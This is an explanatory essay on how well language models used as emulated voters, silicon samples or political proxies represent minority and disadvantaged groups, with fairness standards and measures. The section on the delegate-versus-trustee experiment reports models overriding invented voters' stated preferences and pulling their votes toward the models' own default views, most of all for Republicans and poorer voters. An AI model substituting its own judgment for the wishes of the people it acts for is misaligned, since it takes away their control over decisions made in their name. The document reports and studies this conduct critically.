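# Do Language Models Represent Minority and Disadvantaged Voters as Fairly as Majorities?

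## How an AI can stand in for voters

AI representation means using a computer model's predictions of people's choices in place of the choices themselves. In politics, this usually means giving a language model a short description of a voter, asking how that person would vote, and counting many such answers as if they were ballots. Researchers were testing the idea on American election surveys by 2022. Start-ups now sell versions of it as opinion research, and some writers on democracy imagine software that would one day vote on its owner's behalf. If the predictions are less accurate for some groups, those groups lose influence over the outcome, even if nobody intended it.

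A language model is a program that calculates which words are likely to come next in a text. Developers first train it to predict the next fragment of text across vast quantities of writing, then train it further to hold a conversation and follow rules of behaviour (Lazar and Manuali, 2024, *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*). Its predictions depend on everything that came before. In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), "home" is more likely than "bananas" after "Can you come", but less likely after "Can you eat". Similarly, a description of a voter at the start of the text changes how likely each candidate's name is to follow.

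### One respondent, four steps

Suppose a 58-year-old Black woman who finished high school, calls herself a moderate and follows politics closely took part in the 2020 American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of American voters. She told the interviewer that she had voted for Joe Biden. That answer is her reported vote. It may differ from her actual vote because people sometimes misremember, but ballots are secret, so researchers compare predictions with reported votes.

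*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) describes a procedure that would turn her into an emulated voter. It starts with a voter profile, the description given to the model, which covers race and ethnicity, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics. The profile omits her reported vote because the model has to predict it.

The model then receives the profile with a question about which of the two candidates she would choose. Its answer is her emulated vote.

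A model picks its words partly at random, so the same profile can produce "Biden" on one run and "Trump" on the next. Researchers can ask an odd number of times and take the majority answer, so that three Bidens out of five count as one vote for Biden. Qi and colleagues did this with two models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Claude gave the same answer on all five runs for more than 99% of respondents, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. Taking the majority can reduce random variation, but it doesn't correct a mistake that the model makes on every run.

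Finally, the researchers add her emulated vote to everyone else's and calculate each candidate's share, both for the whole sample and for groups within it, such as women or people without a degree. The 2020 sample in Qi and colleagues' study had 5,141 people. It left out anyone who had not voted, had chosen a third party or had given incomplete answers, so the emulated electorate was missing some citizens before the model predicted anything. Over the whole sample, the predicted Democratic share differed from the reported share by 3.1 percentage points with Claude and 1.4 points with Llama. A small overall gap is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because too many predicted Democratic votes in one group can cancel out too few in another.

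### Silicon samples and digital twins

Argyle and colleagues (2023) coined the term "silicon sample" for a set of respondents that a language model emulates. They used GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model that is now several generations old. For each ANES respondent, they wrote a first-person backstory from up to ten facts, including party, ideology, race, church attendance and home state. They ended it with an unfinished sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for" and recorded the probability the model gave to each candidate's name coming next. They counted a probability above one half for the Republican as a Republican vote.

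The emulated votes matched the reported ones for 85% of respondents in 2012, 87% in 2016 and 89% in 2020. The 2020 figure is the most interesting because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, before the election. GPT-3's estimates of overall vote share were less accurate. It gave Donald Trump an average probability of 47% in 2020, when 41% of respondents reported voting for him, and it underestimated his share in 2016.

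A silicon sample still needs a real survey. People who write on the internet are not a cross-section of the electorate, so a model trained on their writing can't reliably estimate how many voters of each kind there are. Argyle and colleagues therefore took the mix of profiles from the ANES and used GPT-3 only to predict how each profile would vote. This corrects the proportion of each group in the sample, but it does not correct GPT-3's predictions if they are wrong for a particular group, such as rural Hispanic women.

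They also warned that none of this implies a model can simulate a specific individual. A model given only six or seven demographic facts cannot, because it makes the same prediction, apart from chance, for any two people who share those facts, however else they differ. A digital twin is a model set up to do better by imitating one real person from many of that person's earlier answers.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested digital twins based on each person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic choices and background, which had taken people almost two and a half hours on average. In 19 new studies, they put the same questions to the people and their twins. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748. The same method with only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629.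 The twins were better than the demographic profiles at telling people apart, but the correlation with their human counterparts' answers was low for both, at 0.20 for the twins and 0.15 for the profiles.

Peng and colleagues describe a more encouraging earlier project, which built twins of over 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. It reported 85% accuracy on a standard social survey, where 100% means predicting people's answers as well as their own repeated answers do. But the data are not public, so outsiders cannot check how closely the test questions resembled what people had already said in the interviews. For now, it seems unsafe to assume that a more detailed description of a person produces a faithful stand-in.

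### Who proposes this, and for what

Opinion research is the application closest to commercial use. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) describes focus groups in which a campaign could question hundreds or thousands of simulated voters without meeting a real one. According to Peng and colleagues, one start-up in the wider business of digital twins has raised $100 million. Low cost makes the method attractive; Argyle and colleagues' first experiment with GPT-3 cost $29.

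*Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (Verasight, 2026) compared synthetic polls with ordinary ones in 14 races. The typical error on the margin between the candidates was 8.3 points for synthetic polls and 6.4 for same-day averages of ordinary polls. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result. But *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, also concluded that surveys of digital twins estimate public opinion poorly. *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (Deane, 2026) explains that Pew does not use AI to create or model public opinion.

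Emulated votes could also fill in for people who do not turn out. *Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) tests this on data from a city budget vote in Aarau, Switzerland, but takes no position on whether cities should do it.

In 2018, César Hidalgo made a more ambitious proposal, which he called augmented democracy. In an ordinary election, voters have to accept a party's whole programme, including the parts they dislike. Under Hidalgo's proposal, each citizen could have a software agent that learns their preferences and expresses them policy by policy, which would be too much work for most people to do themselves.

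*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tests this with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website, 267 volunteers chose between pairs of policies from a list of 67, all taken from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers and used them to predict the other half's choices from their demographic profiles. The most accurate model, LLaMA-2 7B, was right about 77% of the time. In most comparisons, the models also predicted choices better than the assumption that left-wing voters always pick Lula's policies and right-wing voters always pick Bolsonaro's. Gudiño-Rosero calls the results digital twins, but they are based on a few facts about each person and would count as thin profiles by the definition above. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the volunteers were not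 a representative sample of Brazilians.

The same experiment suggests a more modest use, which is to supplement a small survey with a model's predictions. Choices from 5% of the volunteers accounted for about 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were with the full group. Adding a model's predicted choices for some of the other volunteers raised that figure to about 75%.

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders take the personal agent further in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from their book *Rewiring Democracy*. In the milder version, an assistant recommends how to vote on a long list of ballot measures based on its owner's politics, and asks the owner when the choice is unclear. They also consider letting the assistant cast the vote, which they call far more speculative, and beyond that a legislature of millions of proxies, one for each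 citizen. They argue that proxies could make representation fairer, because poorer people tend to vote less and a proxy open to everyone could lower the barriers that keep them from voting. But a proxy might also guess its owner's views wrongly, favor the views of the company that built it, or be hacked, and citizens who leave political argument to software might lose the habit of forming opinions.

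Lazar and Manuali would not go nearly this far. They argue that where people hold unequal power and disagree deeply, it takes a fair and open procedure to reconcile competing interests, and that a model's predictions should not replace it. They see a better role for language models in the informal side of politics, where citizens look for information and hold leaders to account.

An AI can also stand in for a person in a discussion rather than a vote. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) trained language models to write contributions on a participant's behalf. They used records of small groups in the United Kingdom, three to five people each, who had written down their opinions on a divisive question. A separate model drafted a statement meant to win the whole group's approval, the participants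 criticised it in writing, and the model revised it. The researchers consider a representative good if the process leads to outcomes worth as much, on average, to the group's members as when the real person takes part. A stand-in can meet that standard even if it phrases things quite differently from the real person.

Apart from the commercial research, little of this has been used outside experiments. *Ballot Bots* (2026), an October report by the Texas radio station WOAI, describes Americans who ask chatbots to help them decide whom to support, but these people still cast their own votes. As of December 2026, no public election appears to count votes cast by an AI. The evidence on fairness therefore comes almost entirely from experiments that compare emulated choices with choices people had already reported or made.

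### Two kinds of vote

Those experiments mostly concern two situations. One is the two-candidate election, as in the ANES studies. Each voter makes one choice, and the candidate with more votes wins.

The other is participatory budgeting, in which a city sets aside public money and residents decide how to spend it. Residents propose projects, such as a playground or a meeting place for the elderly. Voters may approve several of them, rank them, or divide a fixed number of points among them. Many projects can win, as long as their total cost fits the budget. The model's task is much harder here, since it has to choose from a long list of local projects instead of between two well-known candidates. Fairness also matters more here, because a group too small to win an election could still get a project it cares about.

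### Where unfairness can enter

A model can connect a profile to a vote only through what it learned in training. Gudiño-Rosero points out that some groups, such as remote indigenous communities without internet access, write almost none of the text that models learn from. For these groups, a model has to rely on what other people have written about them or on voters with similar profiles.

The details included in the profile also affect accuracy, sometimes unpredictably. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites an experiment with a European survey in which simulated country averages were unrelated to the real ones until the researchers gave the model each respondent's country. Qi and colleagues found that leaving race out of the profile increased the errors for racial groups, but leaving out gender made the predicted vote shares of men and women more accurate.

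How the votes are counted also matters. Suppose a candidate really leads by 51% to 49%, and the model understates that candidate's support by 10 points in a group that makes up a fifth of the electorate. The candidate's total drops by 2 points, to 49%, and the other candidate wins. In a participatory budget, how much a minority can get depends on the voting rule. Suppose 60 of 100 residents want one set of projects, 40 want another, and either set would use up all the money. If the city funds the most popular projects first, all the money goes to the projects the 60 want. Under the method of equal shares, which gives each voter an equal part of the budget to spend only on projects that voter supports, the 40 control two-fifths of the money.

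## What it would mean to represent a voter fairly

A model can be fair to a voter in at least four senses, and success in one does not guarantee success in the others.

The most personal standard of fairness is equal accuracy, which means the model is equally likely to predict a person's vote correctly whatever group that person belongs to. If it is right about 92% of white voters and 80% of Black voters, a Black voter is two and a half times as likely as a white voter to have the wrong vote counted in her name (20% versus 8%).

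Someone forecasting an election would care more about correct totals. A model gets a group's totals right if each candidate's share of the group's emulated votes matches that candidate's share of the group's reported votes. The gap between the two shares is the group share error, which Qi and colleagues call misrepresentation error.

Visible dissent requires the emulated votes to include people who disagree with most of their own group, in roughly the right numbers and in the right parts of the group.

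Due influence means that a group has as much effect on the outcome as its size warrants. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge (1999) argues in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* that when interests conflict, a legislature should exercise power on behalf of each group in proportion to its numbers.

### How the four come apart

A model could predict the votes of two groups of 100 voters and get 10 wrong in each, making it 90% accurate for both. In the first group, it mistakes five Democrats for Republicans and five Republicans for Democrats, so the errors cancel and the predicted totals are correct. In the second, it mistakes ten Republicans for Democrats, which makes the predicted Democratic share 10 points too high. The errors in the second group are systematic, meaning that they go in the same direction for many members of the group, so adding up the votes does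 not remove them.

A model can also get the totals right while getting many individual votes wrong. If 60 of 100 voters chose Biden and 40 chose Trump, a model could assign the wrong candidate to 20 voters on each side and still report 60 to 40. That might not matter to a pollster, but personal agents casting real votes this way would be wrong for 40 of the 100 voters.

A model can miss a group's dissenters even when it gets the group's total exactly right. The political theorist Iris Marion Young saw this danger in human representatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes an example in which a Latino representative may end up speaking for straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian ones. Suppose that a group of 100 voters contains a subgroup of 20. Fifteen of those 20 support a candidate whom most of the group opposes, and so do 15 of the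 other 80. If a model predicts that none of the 20 and 30 of the 80 support this candidate, it gets the group's total of 30% right but puts the subgroup's support at zero instead of 75%.

Short voter profiles make this kind of mistake more likely, because people who share a profile get the same prediction. If 70% of the people with a certain profile vote Democratic, the most accurate single guess for each of them is "Democrat". That guess is right 70% of the time, but it counts the other 30% as Democratic voters too. Assigning the votes at random in a 70–30 ratio would get the total about right but would be correct for only 58% of individuals.

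Mansbridge describes a human version of the problem called essentialism, which is the assumption that all members of a group share an essential identity. People who assume this tend to treat the interests of a group's weaker members as the same as those of its dominant ones. Mansbridge thinks Black Americans were better represented in debate with both William Gray III and George Crockett in Congress than with only one of them. Gray, who chaired the House Budget Committee, did not support the Congressional Black Caucus's alternative budget. Crockett condemned the State Department for refusing Yasir Arafat a visa. Nobody can predict where a debate will go, so a group needs several people who can voice its internal disagreements.

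Voters can lack due influence even if every prediction is correct. In the earlier city budget example, a model could predict all 100 votes correctly, and the 40 residents in the minority would still get nothing if the city funded the most popular projects first. Conversely, if a candidate leads by 20 points, a model can overstate that candidate's support by 5 points in one group without changing the winner.

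What counts as "due" also depends on the decision. In a presidential election, a group with 40% of the votes can expect those votes to be counted equally, but it can't expect a proportional share of the result, because the presidency can't be divided. Money is easier to divide, and voting theorists have a minimum guarantee for such cases called justified representation.

### Why equal predictions would be unfair

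Groups of voters want different things and vote differently, so a model that predicted the same votes for all of them would misrepresent them. In hiring and lending, a common test of fairness is whether different groups get the good outcome at the same rate, for example whether women are hired, or Black applicants are given loans, as often as others. That test has some appeal because all the applicants want the same thing.

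Suppose 90% of one group and 50% of another group of the same size voted Democratic. A model that predicts 70% for both treats them alike and gets the overall total right, but it is off by 20 points for each group.

Ignoring group membership, another familiar idea of equal treatment, is not reliably fair either. Qi and colleagues found that leaving race out of the profile can make the errors for racial groups larger. A better aim is to predict each group's votes about as accurately as any other's. The predicted votes should differ between groups by the same amount as the real votes do.

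### Four kinds of minority

The word "minority" can refer to people who are few in number, people who are socially disadvantaged, people who hold an unpopular view, or people who support a small party. Some groups fit more than one description, such as remote indigenous communities, which are usually both small and disadvantaged. But a group often fits one description and not another, so it matters which one a fairness test uses.

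A disadvantaged group can also be a majority. Most American adults, for example, have no bachelor's degree, and they are disadvantaged in income and status. A researcher who checked only small groups would skip these voters, even though errors about them affect the overall result most. A 5-point error about a group that makes up 60% of the electorate moves the overall total by 3 points, while the same error about a group that makes up 5% moves it by a quarter of a point. The model has misrepresented the smaller group just as badly, but the error barely changes the total.

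Left-handers, by contrast, are a minority with little political disadvantage. In 1981 James Morone and Theodore Marmor used them to ridicule the idea that public bodies should mirror the population, asking whether it would also apply to redheads, Lithuanians or the uneducated. Mansbridge takes the question seriously and argues that left-handers should have a voice in a discussion when their experience bears on it, as it does in the design of surgical instruments, and should have their share of the votes whenever their interests conflict with other people's.

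To decide which groups deserve special measures, Mansbridge would first ask why a group has fewer legislators than chance would produce, then whether its members think they can represent themselves, and whether dominant groups ever deliberately made it difficult or illegal for them to do so. These questions concern seats in a legislature, but they could also help researchers choose which groups to check first in an emulated electorate. Women clearly qualify, even though they are not few in number, because the law long kept them from voting. Voters without a degree are harder to classify, because although few members of Congress lack a degree, it is less obvious that anyone deliberately excluded people for lacking one.

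People with unpopular views may be rich, educated and white, or they may be a minority within a minority. A Black Republican, for example, belongs to a disadvantaged group and disagrees with most of it, yet supports one of the country's two main parties. A model could get the total for Black voters right and still misrepresent this person by assigning the Republican votes to the wrong people. Qi and colleagues left third-party voters out of their 2020 sample, so fairness measures based on it can't show at all how a model treats supporters of small parties.

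### Wishes or interests

All four standards assume that a good stand-in copies what the voter would choose. Political theorists have long disagreed about whether a representative should do that. A delegate follows constituents' expressed wishes, while a trustee acts on independent judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates the delegate view most strongly with James Madison. Edmund Burke made the classic case for trustees in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative who sacrificed his judgement to their opinion would betray them.

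Hanna Pitkin, whose 1967 book *The Concept of Representation* still frames much of the debate, thought both sides were partly right. She held that representing people means acting in their interest, but in a way that responds to what they want. Their interests and their wishes can conflict for a time, but if the conflict is serious and lasting, something has gone wrong.

Pitkin also separated descriptive representation, which depends on how closely a representative resembles the people represented, from substantive representation, which depends on what the representative does for them. A silicon sample aims for descriptive representation, since it is meant to resemble the electorate. Software that casts its owner's vote acts on that person's behalf, so it would also have to meet the substantive standard.

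Young thought that people need their interests, opinions and perspectives represented. Interests are whatever affects their prospects in life, such as money. Opinions are their values and priorities, and perspectives show in the questions they raise in public discussion. An emulated vote can express an opinion and perhaps serve an interest, but a choice between two candidates cannot convey a perspective.

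Mansbridge's work suggests a further limit. Disadvantaged groups gain most from representatives who share their experience when the groups distrust outsiders, or when their interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that people have not yet worked out positions on an issue. When interests are uncrystallized, a model has no settled opinion to copy.

Trustees pose a different problem because theorists do not agree on how to measure a person's interests, so many political scientists have studied expressed preferences instead. Experiments that judge emulated votes against reported votes do the same.

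### Models as delegates and trustees

*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and Bakker, 2026), presented in March at the computational linguistics conference EACL, tested what happens when a model plays each role. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. The versions tested are much weaker than the strongest models of December 2026.

GPT-4o invented 100 American voters and wrote a biography for each. There were 39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents, and 60 had no bachelor's degree. The models then cast these voters' ballots on ten contested proposals, such as universal healthcare and more immigration, and on five where experts largely agree, such as requiring vaccination for public school. Each proposal also had a version with the opposite meaning.

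As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well off the person would be if the proposal passed and if it failed, on a scale from 0 to 100. In one version it gave separate scores for the short and long term, and the researchers took a weighted average. In another it scored six five-year periods, and the researchers weighted each period α times as much as the one before, with α between 0 and 1. If α is 1, all six periods count equally. If α is 0.5, the last counts about 3% as much as the first. The model then voted for the option with the higher weighted score.

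One of the invented voters was Margaret Thompson, a staunch Republican in poor health who was helping to support her daughter and grandchildren. Acting as her delegate, GPT-4o voted against a proposed government pension for everyone over 65, citing her belief in self-reliance. It voted for the pension when acting as her trustee, having scored it 85 for the short term and 90 for the long term, compared with 50 and 40 without it.

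The researchers also asked each model for its own view of every proposal, without giving it a voter to represent. These default views leaned liberal on the contested proposals. The table shows how often the votes on those proposals agreed with the model's default when the trustee gave heavy weight to the long term. The rows for voter groups are averages over the four models.

| | As delegate | As trustee |
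|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican voters | 19% | 62% |
| Independent voters | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic voters | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

The trustee shrank the gap between Democrats and Republicans from 73 points to 24, mostly by moving Republicans towards the model's own opinions. It also moved poorer voters much further than richer ones, by 22 points against 5. With such trustees, poorer people's expressed wishes would count for less than richer people's.

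The case for trustees rests on the other five proposals. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% under delegates to nearly 100% under trustees. Across all five topics, agreement with experts rose from 68% to 87% for Republicans and from 79% to 88% for people on low incomes. But the models' default views also matched the experts' almost every time, so the experiment cannot show whether the trustees reasoned well about each person's welfare or just repeated those defaults.

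Some of the scores also contradict each other. As a trustee, GPT-4o mini supported allowing genetically modified food for all 100 people and also supported banning it for 97% of them. Fulay and colleagues suspect that this model was too weak for the task. Because no real voters took part, nobody can check whether the delegates predicted votes correctly or whether the trustees would have made anyone better off.

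These trustees also differ from Burke's because they acted for one voter at a time, while Burke wanted members of Parliament to serve the interest of the whole nation. Andrew Rehfeld, another theorist in the Stanford entry, argues that the old debate treats several issues as one: whose good a representative pursues, whose judgement the representative relies on, and how far displeased voters can punish the representative. The trustee models pursued one person's good and relied on their own judgement, and no one could punish them.

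### Can a prediction represent anyone?

That last point leads to an objection that better accuracy cannot answer. Lazar and Manuali hold that citizens' equal control over collective decisions is what authorises officials to act for them and keeps those officials accountable. Applied to emulated votes, the argument runs as follows:

1. Casting a vote in someone's name means using political power on that person's behalf.
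2. This is legitimate only if the person has authorised it and can hold whoever does it to account.
3. A voter whose choice a model predicts has authorised nothing. She may not even know about the prediction, and a correct guess about her wishes is not her permission.
4. She cannot hold the model to account either. It has no office to lose, and she cannot inspect how it reached its answer.
5. So the model does not represent her, however accurate it is.

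The best reply starts with the point that some representation needs no formal mandate. Some legislators speak for people outside their districts, who never voted for them and cannot remove them. The philosopher Wendy Salkin, in *Democracy within, justice without*, argues that unelected spokespeople can be vital to oppressed and marginalised groups because they give these groups at least a partial, imperfect say. Mansbridge adds that, for counting votes, democratic theory requires power in proportion to numbers but does not prescribe a mechanism for delivering it.

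A suitable arrangement could also provide the missing authorisation and accountability. A citizen could choose a software agent, check and correct each vote before it counts, and dismiss the agent at any time. Gudiño-Rosero similarly describes digital twins as assistants that help citizens explore and express their preferences. If the agent went wrong, the citizen could hold the company or city that ran it responsible. Lazar and Manuali concede that politicians often represent voters poorly and that well-designed agents could follow people's preferences more faithfully.

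This reply seems strong for an agent that its owner has chosen and can overrule. It is much weaker for an electorate emulated from survey profiles, and Salkin's own work helps to show why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Salkin thinks an audience may treat someone as speaking for a group only under strict conditions. These include having reason to believe that the person knows enough to speak for the group, and that the group has authorised them or would do so. A city council that treated emulated votes as representing its poorest district would need to know that the residents would agree, and the obvious way to find out is to ask them. It is even harder to establish consent for people who chose not to vote.

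Lazar and Manuali's main objections to AI representatives are different, and some apply even to an agent that its owner has authorised. They argue that people accept losing a majority vote partly because they can see how they lost, which is difficult when an opaque model is involved. This worry is less serious if agents only fill in the ballots, because anyone can still check the count. Their other two points are harder to answer. People who leave politics to software miss the experience of taking part. They also lose the chance to change their minds by arguing with opponents, while the agent keeps predicting from the views they held when it last asked.

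Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, doubt that there is a single collective will for a model to find. In one of their examples, seven voters rank three options. Four prefer A to B to C, two prefer B to C to A, and one prefers C to B to A. If only first choices count, A wins with four votes. If each voter gives two points to a first choice and one to a second, B beats A by nine points to eight. The winner depends on the method of counting, even though every preference is known. They also worry that if a system were said to embody exactly what the people want, its operators could dismiss opponents as enemies of the people's will. They would use AI summaries of public opinion to inform debate, but not to make binding decisions.

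## How unfair representation is measured

Researchers use several measures because no single one captures every way a model can misrepresent voters. Qi and colleagues define four for two-candidate elections: individual accuracy, group share error, worst-group error and gap amplification. Research on surveys also uses the spread ratio, which compares the variation in emulated answers to the variation in human answers.

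### Five measures

Individual accuracy is the share of people whose emulated vote equals their reported vote. If C of N people have matching votes, then

individual accuracy = C ÷ N

Researchers can test whether a model is equally accurate for different groups by calculating its accuracy separately for each one. Suppose a model is correct for 86% of the people in a group that makes up nine-tenths of the sample, and for 70% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 84%, which doesn't show the difference between the groups.

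Accuracy also needs to be compared with a baseline. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built the digital twins from two-hour interviews mentioned earlier. In a 2026 revision, they emulated the same 1,052 American adults with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Given only demographic facts, the model was right 60.4% of the time on 150 questions from a long-running social survey. Always guessing the most common answer to each question would have been right 59.3% of the time, while being wrong about everyone who disagreed with the majority.

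For totals, let Rᵢ be the share of group i that reported voting Democratic, and Eᵢ the share whose emulated vote is Democratic. Then

group share error = |Eᵢ − Rᵢ|

The vertical bars drop the direction of the error, though researchers often report a signed version too, which shows which party gains. Worst-group error is the largest of these errors:

worst-group error = the maximum of |Eᵢ − Rᵢ| over all groups i

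Both measures test for correct totals. Worst-group error also catches problems in groups that researchers might not think to check. Qi and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the 2020 data, both models came within 5 points for Black and Hispanic voters, the minorities that such studies examine most often, but overstated Native American voters' support for the Democrats by about 14 points.

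Gap amplification shows whether the differences between groups are the right size. With two groups,

gap amplification = (E₁ − E₂) ÷ (R₁ − R₂)

If 54% of women and 48% of men voted Democratic, and the emulated figures are 58% and 40%, the gap has grown from 6 points to 18 and the amplification is 3. A value of 1 means that the model reproduces the real gap, and a value below 1 means that it flattens it. For more than two groups, Qi and colleagues fit a straight line to the reported and emulated shares, with more weight on larger groups, and take its slope:

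gap amplification = Σ nᵢ(Rᵢ − R)(Eᵢ − E) ÷ Σ nᵢ(Rᵢ − R)²

Here nᵢ is the number of people in group i, and R and E are the shares for the whole sample.

Amplification is also based on totals, but it only measures how groups compare with each other. A model that makes every group 10 points too Democratic still has an amplification of 1, the ideal value. And when two groups vote almost alike, a small error can produce a high amplification. If a real gap of 1 point becomes 4 points, the amplification is 4, even though each group's share may be off by only 1.5 points.

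The spread ratio comes closest to measuring visible dissent:

spread ratio = standard deviation of emulated answers ÷ standard deviation of human answers

The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between an answer and the average. If the ratio of the emulated people's standard deviation to the real people's is below 1, the emulated people agree with each other more than the real ones do. Park and colleagues found a ratio of 0.70 when Claude Opus 5.5 was given only demographic facts, and 0.87 when it was given people's interviews and survey answers.

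This ratio can differ greatly depending on whether researchers calculate it within groups or across the whole sample. Suppose two groups of equal size voted 70% and 30% Democratic, and a model predicts 100% and 0%. Half the emulated electorate still votes Democratic, so the overall ratio is 1. Within each group the ratio is zero, because the model predicts no dissenters. Even a ratio of 1 within a group does not prove that the model predicts dissent for the right people.

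None of the five measures captures due influence, which also depends on how the votes are counted.

### Equal accuracy can still cost a group support

Suppose there are two candidates, and a model predicts the wrong one for a random 15% of voters in every group. The model is perfectly fair by the standard of equal accuracy.

In a group that splits 50–50, the errors cancel out and the emulated split is still 50–50. In a group that votes 90% Democratic they can't cancel, because there are nine Democrats to misread for every Republican. Out of 100 voters, the model on average keeps 76.5 of the 90 Democrats and wrongly adds 1.5 of the 10 Republicans, which makes 78%. In general, if a share p of a group supports a candidate and the model errs with probability e,

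emulated share = e + p × (1 − 2e)

With the numbers above, this is 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.78, so the group's preferred candidate loses 12 points. The loss is only 3 points in a group that splits 60–40, and 15 in a unanimous group. Cohesive groups therefore lose the most. This matters more for minorities, who often depend on voting together to have any influence, than for majorities, who can usually lose as many points and still win.

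Random errors also shrink the gaps between groups. The real gap of 40 points between the 90% group and the 50% group becomes 28 points, a gap amplification of 0.7. So random errors can't explain the exaggerated gender gaps that Qi and colleagues found, where amplification was well above 1.

### Accuracy can reward erasure

As the earlier 70–30 example showed, the most accurate single guess for a group predicts no dissenting votes. In the 90% group, predicting a Democratic vote for everyone raises accuracy from 85% to 90%. The table compares this method and the random errors with a third method, which assigns votes at random in a 90–10 ratio.

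| Method | Individual accuracy | Emulated Democratic share | Group share error | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors in 15% of votes | 85% | 78% | 12 points | 1.38 |
| Same vote for everyone | 90% | 100% | 10 points | 0 |
| Random votes in a 90–10 ratio | 82% | 90% | 0 points | 1 |

Choosing a method by accuracy alone would favor the one that predicts no dissent. The least accurate method is the only one that gets both the total and the amount of dissent right, though it assigns most of the dissent to the wrong people.

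Taking the majority of several runs can have the same effect. Qi and colleagues give the example of a group that votes 60% Democratic, in which the model also predicts "Democrat" for each member on 60% of runs. If every member gets "Democrat" in three runs out of five, the majority answer is "Democrat" for all of them, and the emulated share rises to 100%. Averaging the runs would have kept it at 60%. For the two models in their study, the choice between majority and average changed any group's error by at most 1.5 points, because the models usually repeated the same answer.

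### Small groups

The figure for Native American voters in 2020 is based on 89 people, so one changed vote moves the group's share by 1.1 points. When Qi and colleagues used the majority answer from three runs of Claude instead of the answer from one run, the error for this group rose from 12.4 to 13.5 points, equivalent to one respondent.

They deal with this by calculating a 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true error in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. Each person scores +1 if the model wrongly labeled them a Democrat, −1 if it wrongly labeled them a Republican, and 0 if it was right. The average score is the group's signed error. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of this average, where the standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the group's size.

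Suppose that in a group of 89, a model counts 16 Republicans as Democrats and 4 Democrats as Republicans. The signed error is 12 out of 89, or 13.5 points, and the interval runs from about 4 to 23 points. With the same error rates in a group of 8,900, the interval would run from about 12.5 to 14.4 points.

Qi and colleagues call a group misrepresented only if the interval for its error excludes zero. This limits false alarms but can miss real errors in small groups. In the group of 89, a true error of 5 points would usually go unnoticed. They also leave out groups with fewer than 30 people, so Native American voters do not appear in their 2012 and 2016 results. The model may therefore treat a small group unfairly even when the results show no proven error for it.

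When many groups are each tested at the 95% confidence level, even a perfectly fair model would look unfair to about one group in 20 by chance.

### Overlapping identities

A model might be fair to women and to Hispanic voters overall but unfair to Hispanic women. Checking for this requires splitting groups into smaller ones, which makes the estimates noisier. When Qi and colleagues split racial groups by gender, Claude's worst-group error for 2012 rose from 5.1 points to 13.9. Some increase was likely even if gender made no difference, because the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be high.

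To separate bias from noise, they used a shuffling test:

1. Keep each respondent's race, reported vote and emulated vote.
2. Within each racial group, reassign the labels "man" and "woman" at random. Every subgroup keeps its size, but the labels no longer mean anything.
3. Calculate the worst-group error for the shuffled subgroups.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the shuffled error is at least as large as the real one.

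For Claude, this happened in 1% of shuffles for 2012 and 2.5% for 2016, so noise is an unlikely explanation in those years. For 2020 it happened in nearly all of them, so the worst-group error of 14.3 points is not evidence of a gender effect. Llama's error was statistically significant at the usual 5% level only in 2016.

A low percentage shows that gender matters within racial groups, but not that combining race and gender has an effect beyond their separate effects. For example, a model that makes all men look too Republican will also make Hispanic men look too Republican.

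Another way to rule out chance is to check whether an error recurs. For Hispanic men and for Hispanic voters with at most a high school education, the emulated Democratic share was 15 to 22 points too low in several elections and with both models. Some of these subgroups had more than 200 people. Even so, Qi and colleagues do not claim that their subgroup results show more misrepresentation than small samples would produce.

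### People who contradict themselves

When Park and colleagues repeated their survey after two weeks, participants gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, given both interviews and survey answers, matched people's original answers 72.8% of the time, which is 92% of the rate at which participants matched themselves. The project's earlier score of 85%, with GPT-4o, is the same kind of ratio.

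Dividing a model's accuracy by people's own consistency is reasonable, since a model shouldn't be expected to predict answers that people themselves don't repeat. But it makes weak methods look better than they are. Predicting the most common answer for everyone would score 75%. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency a model closes. Claude closes about 5% of the gap when given only demographic facts, and about 67% when given interviews and survey answers.

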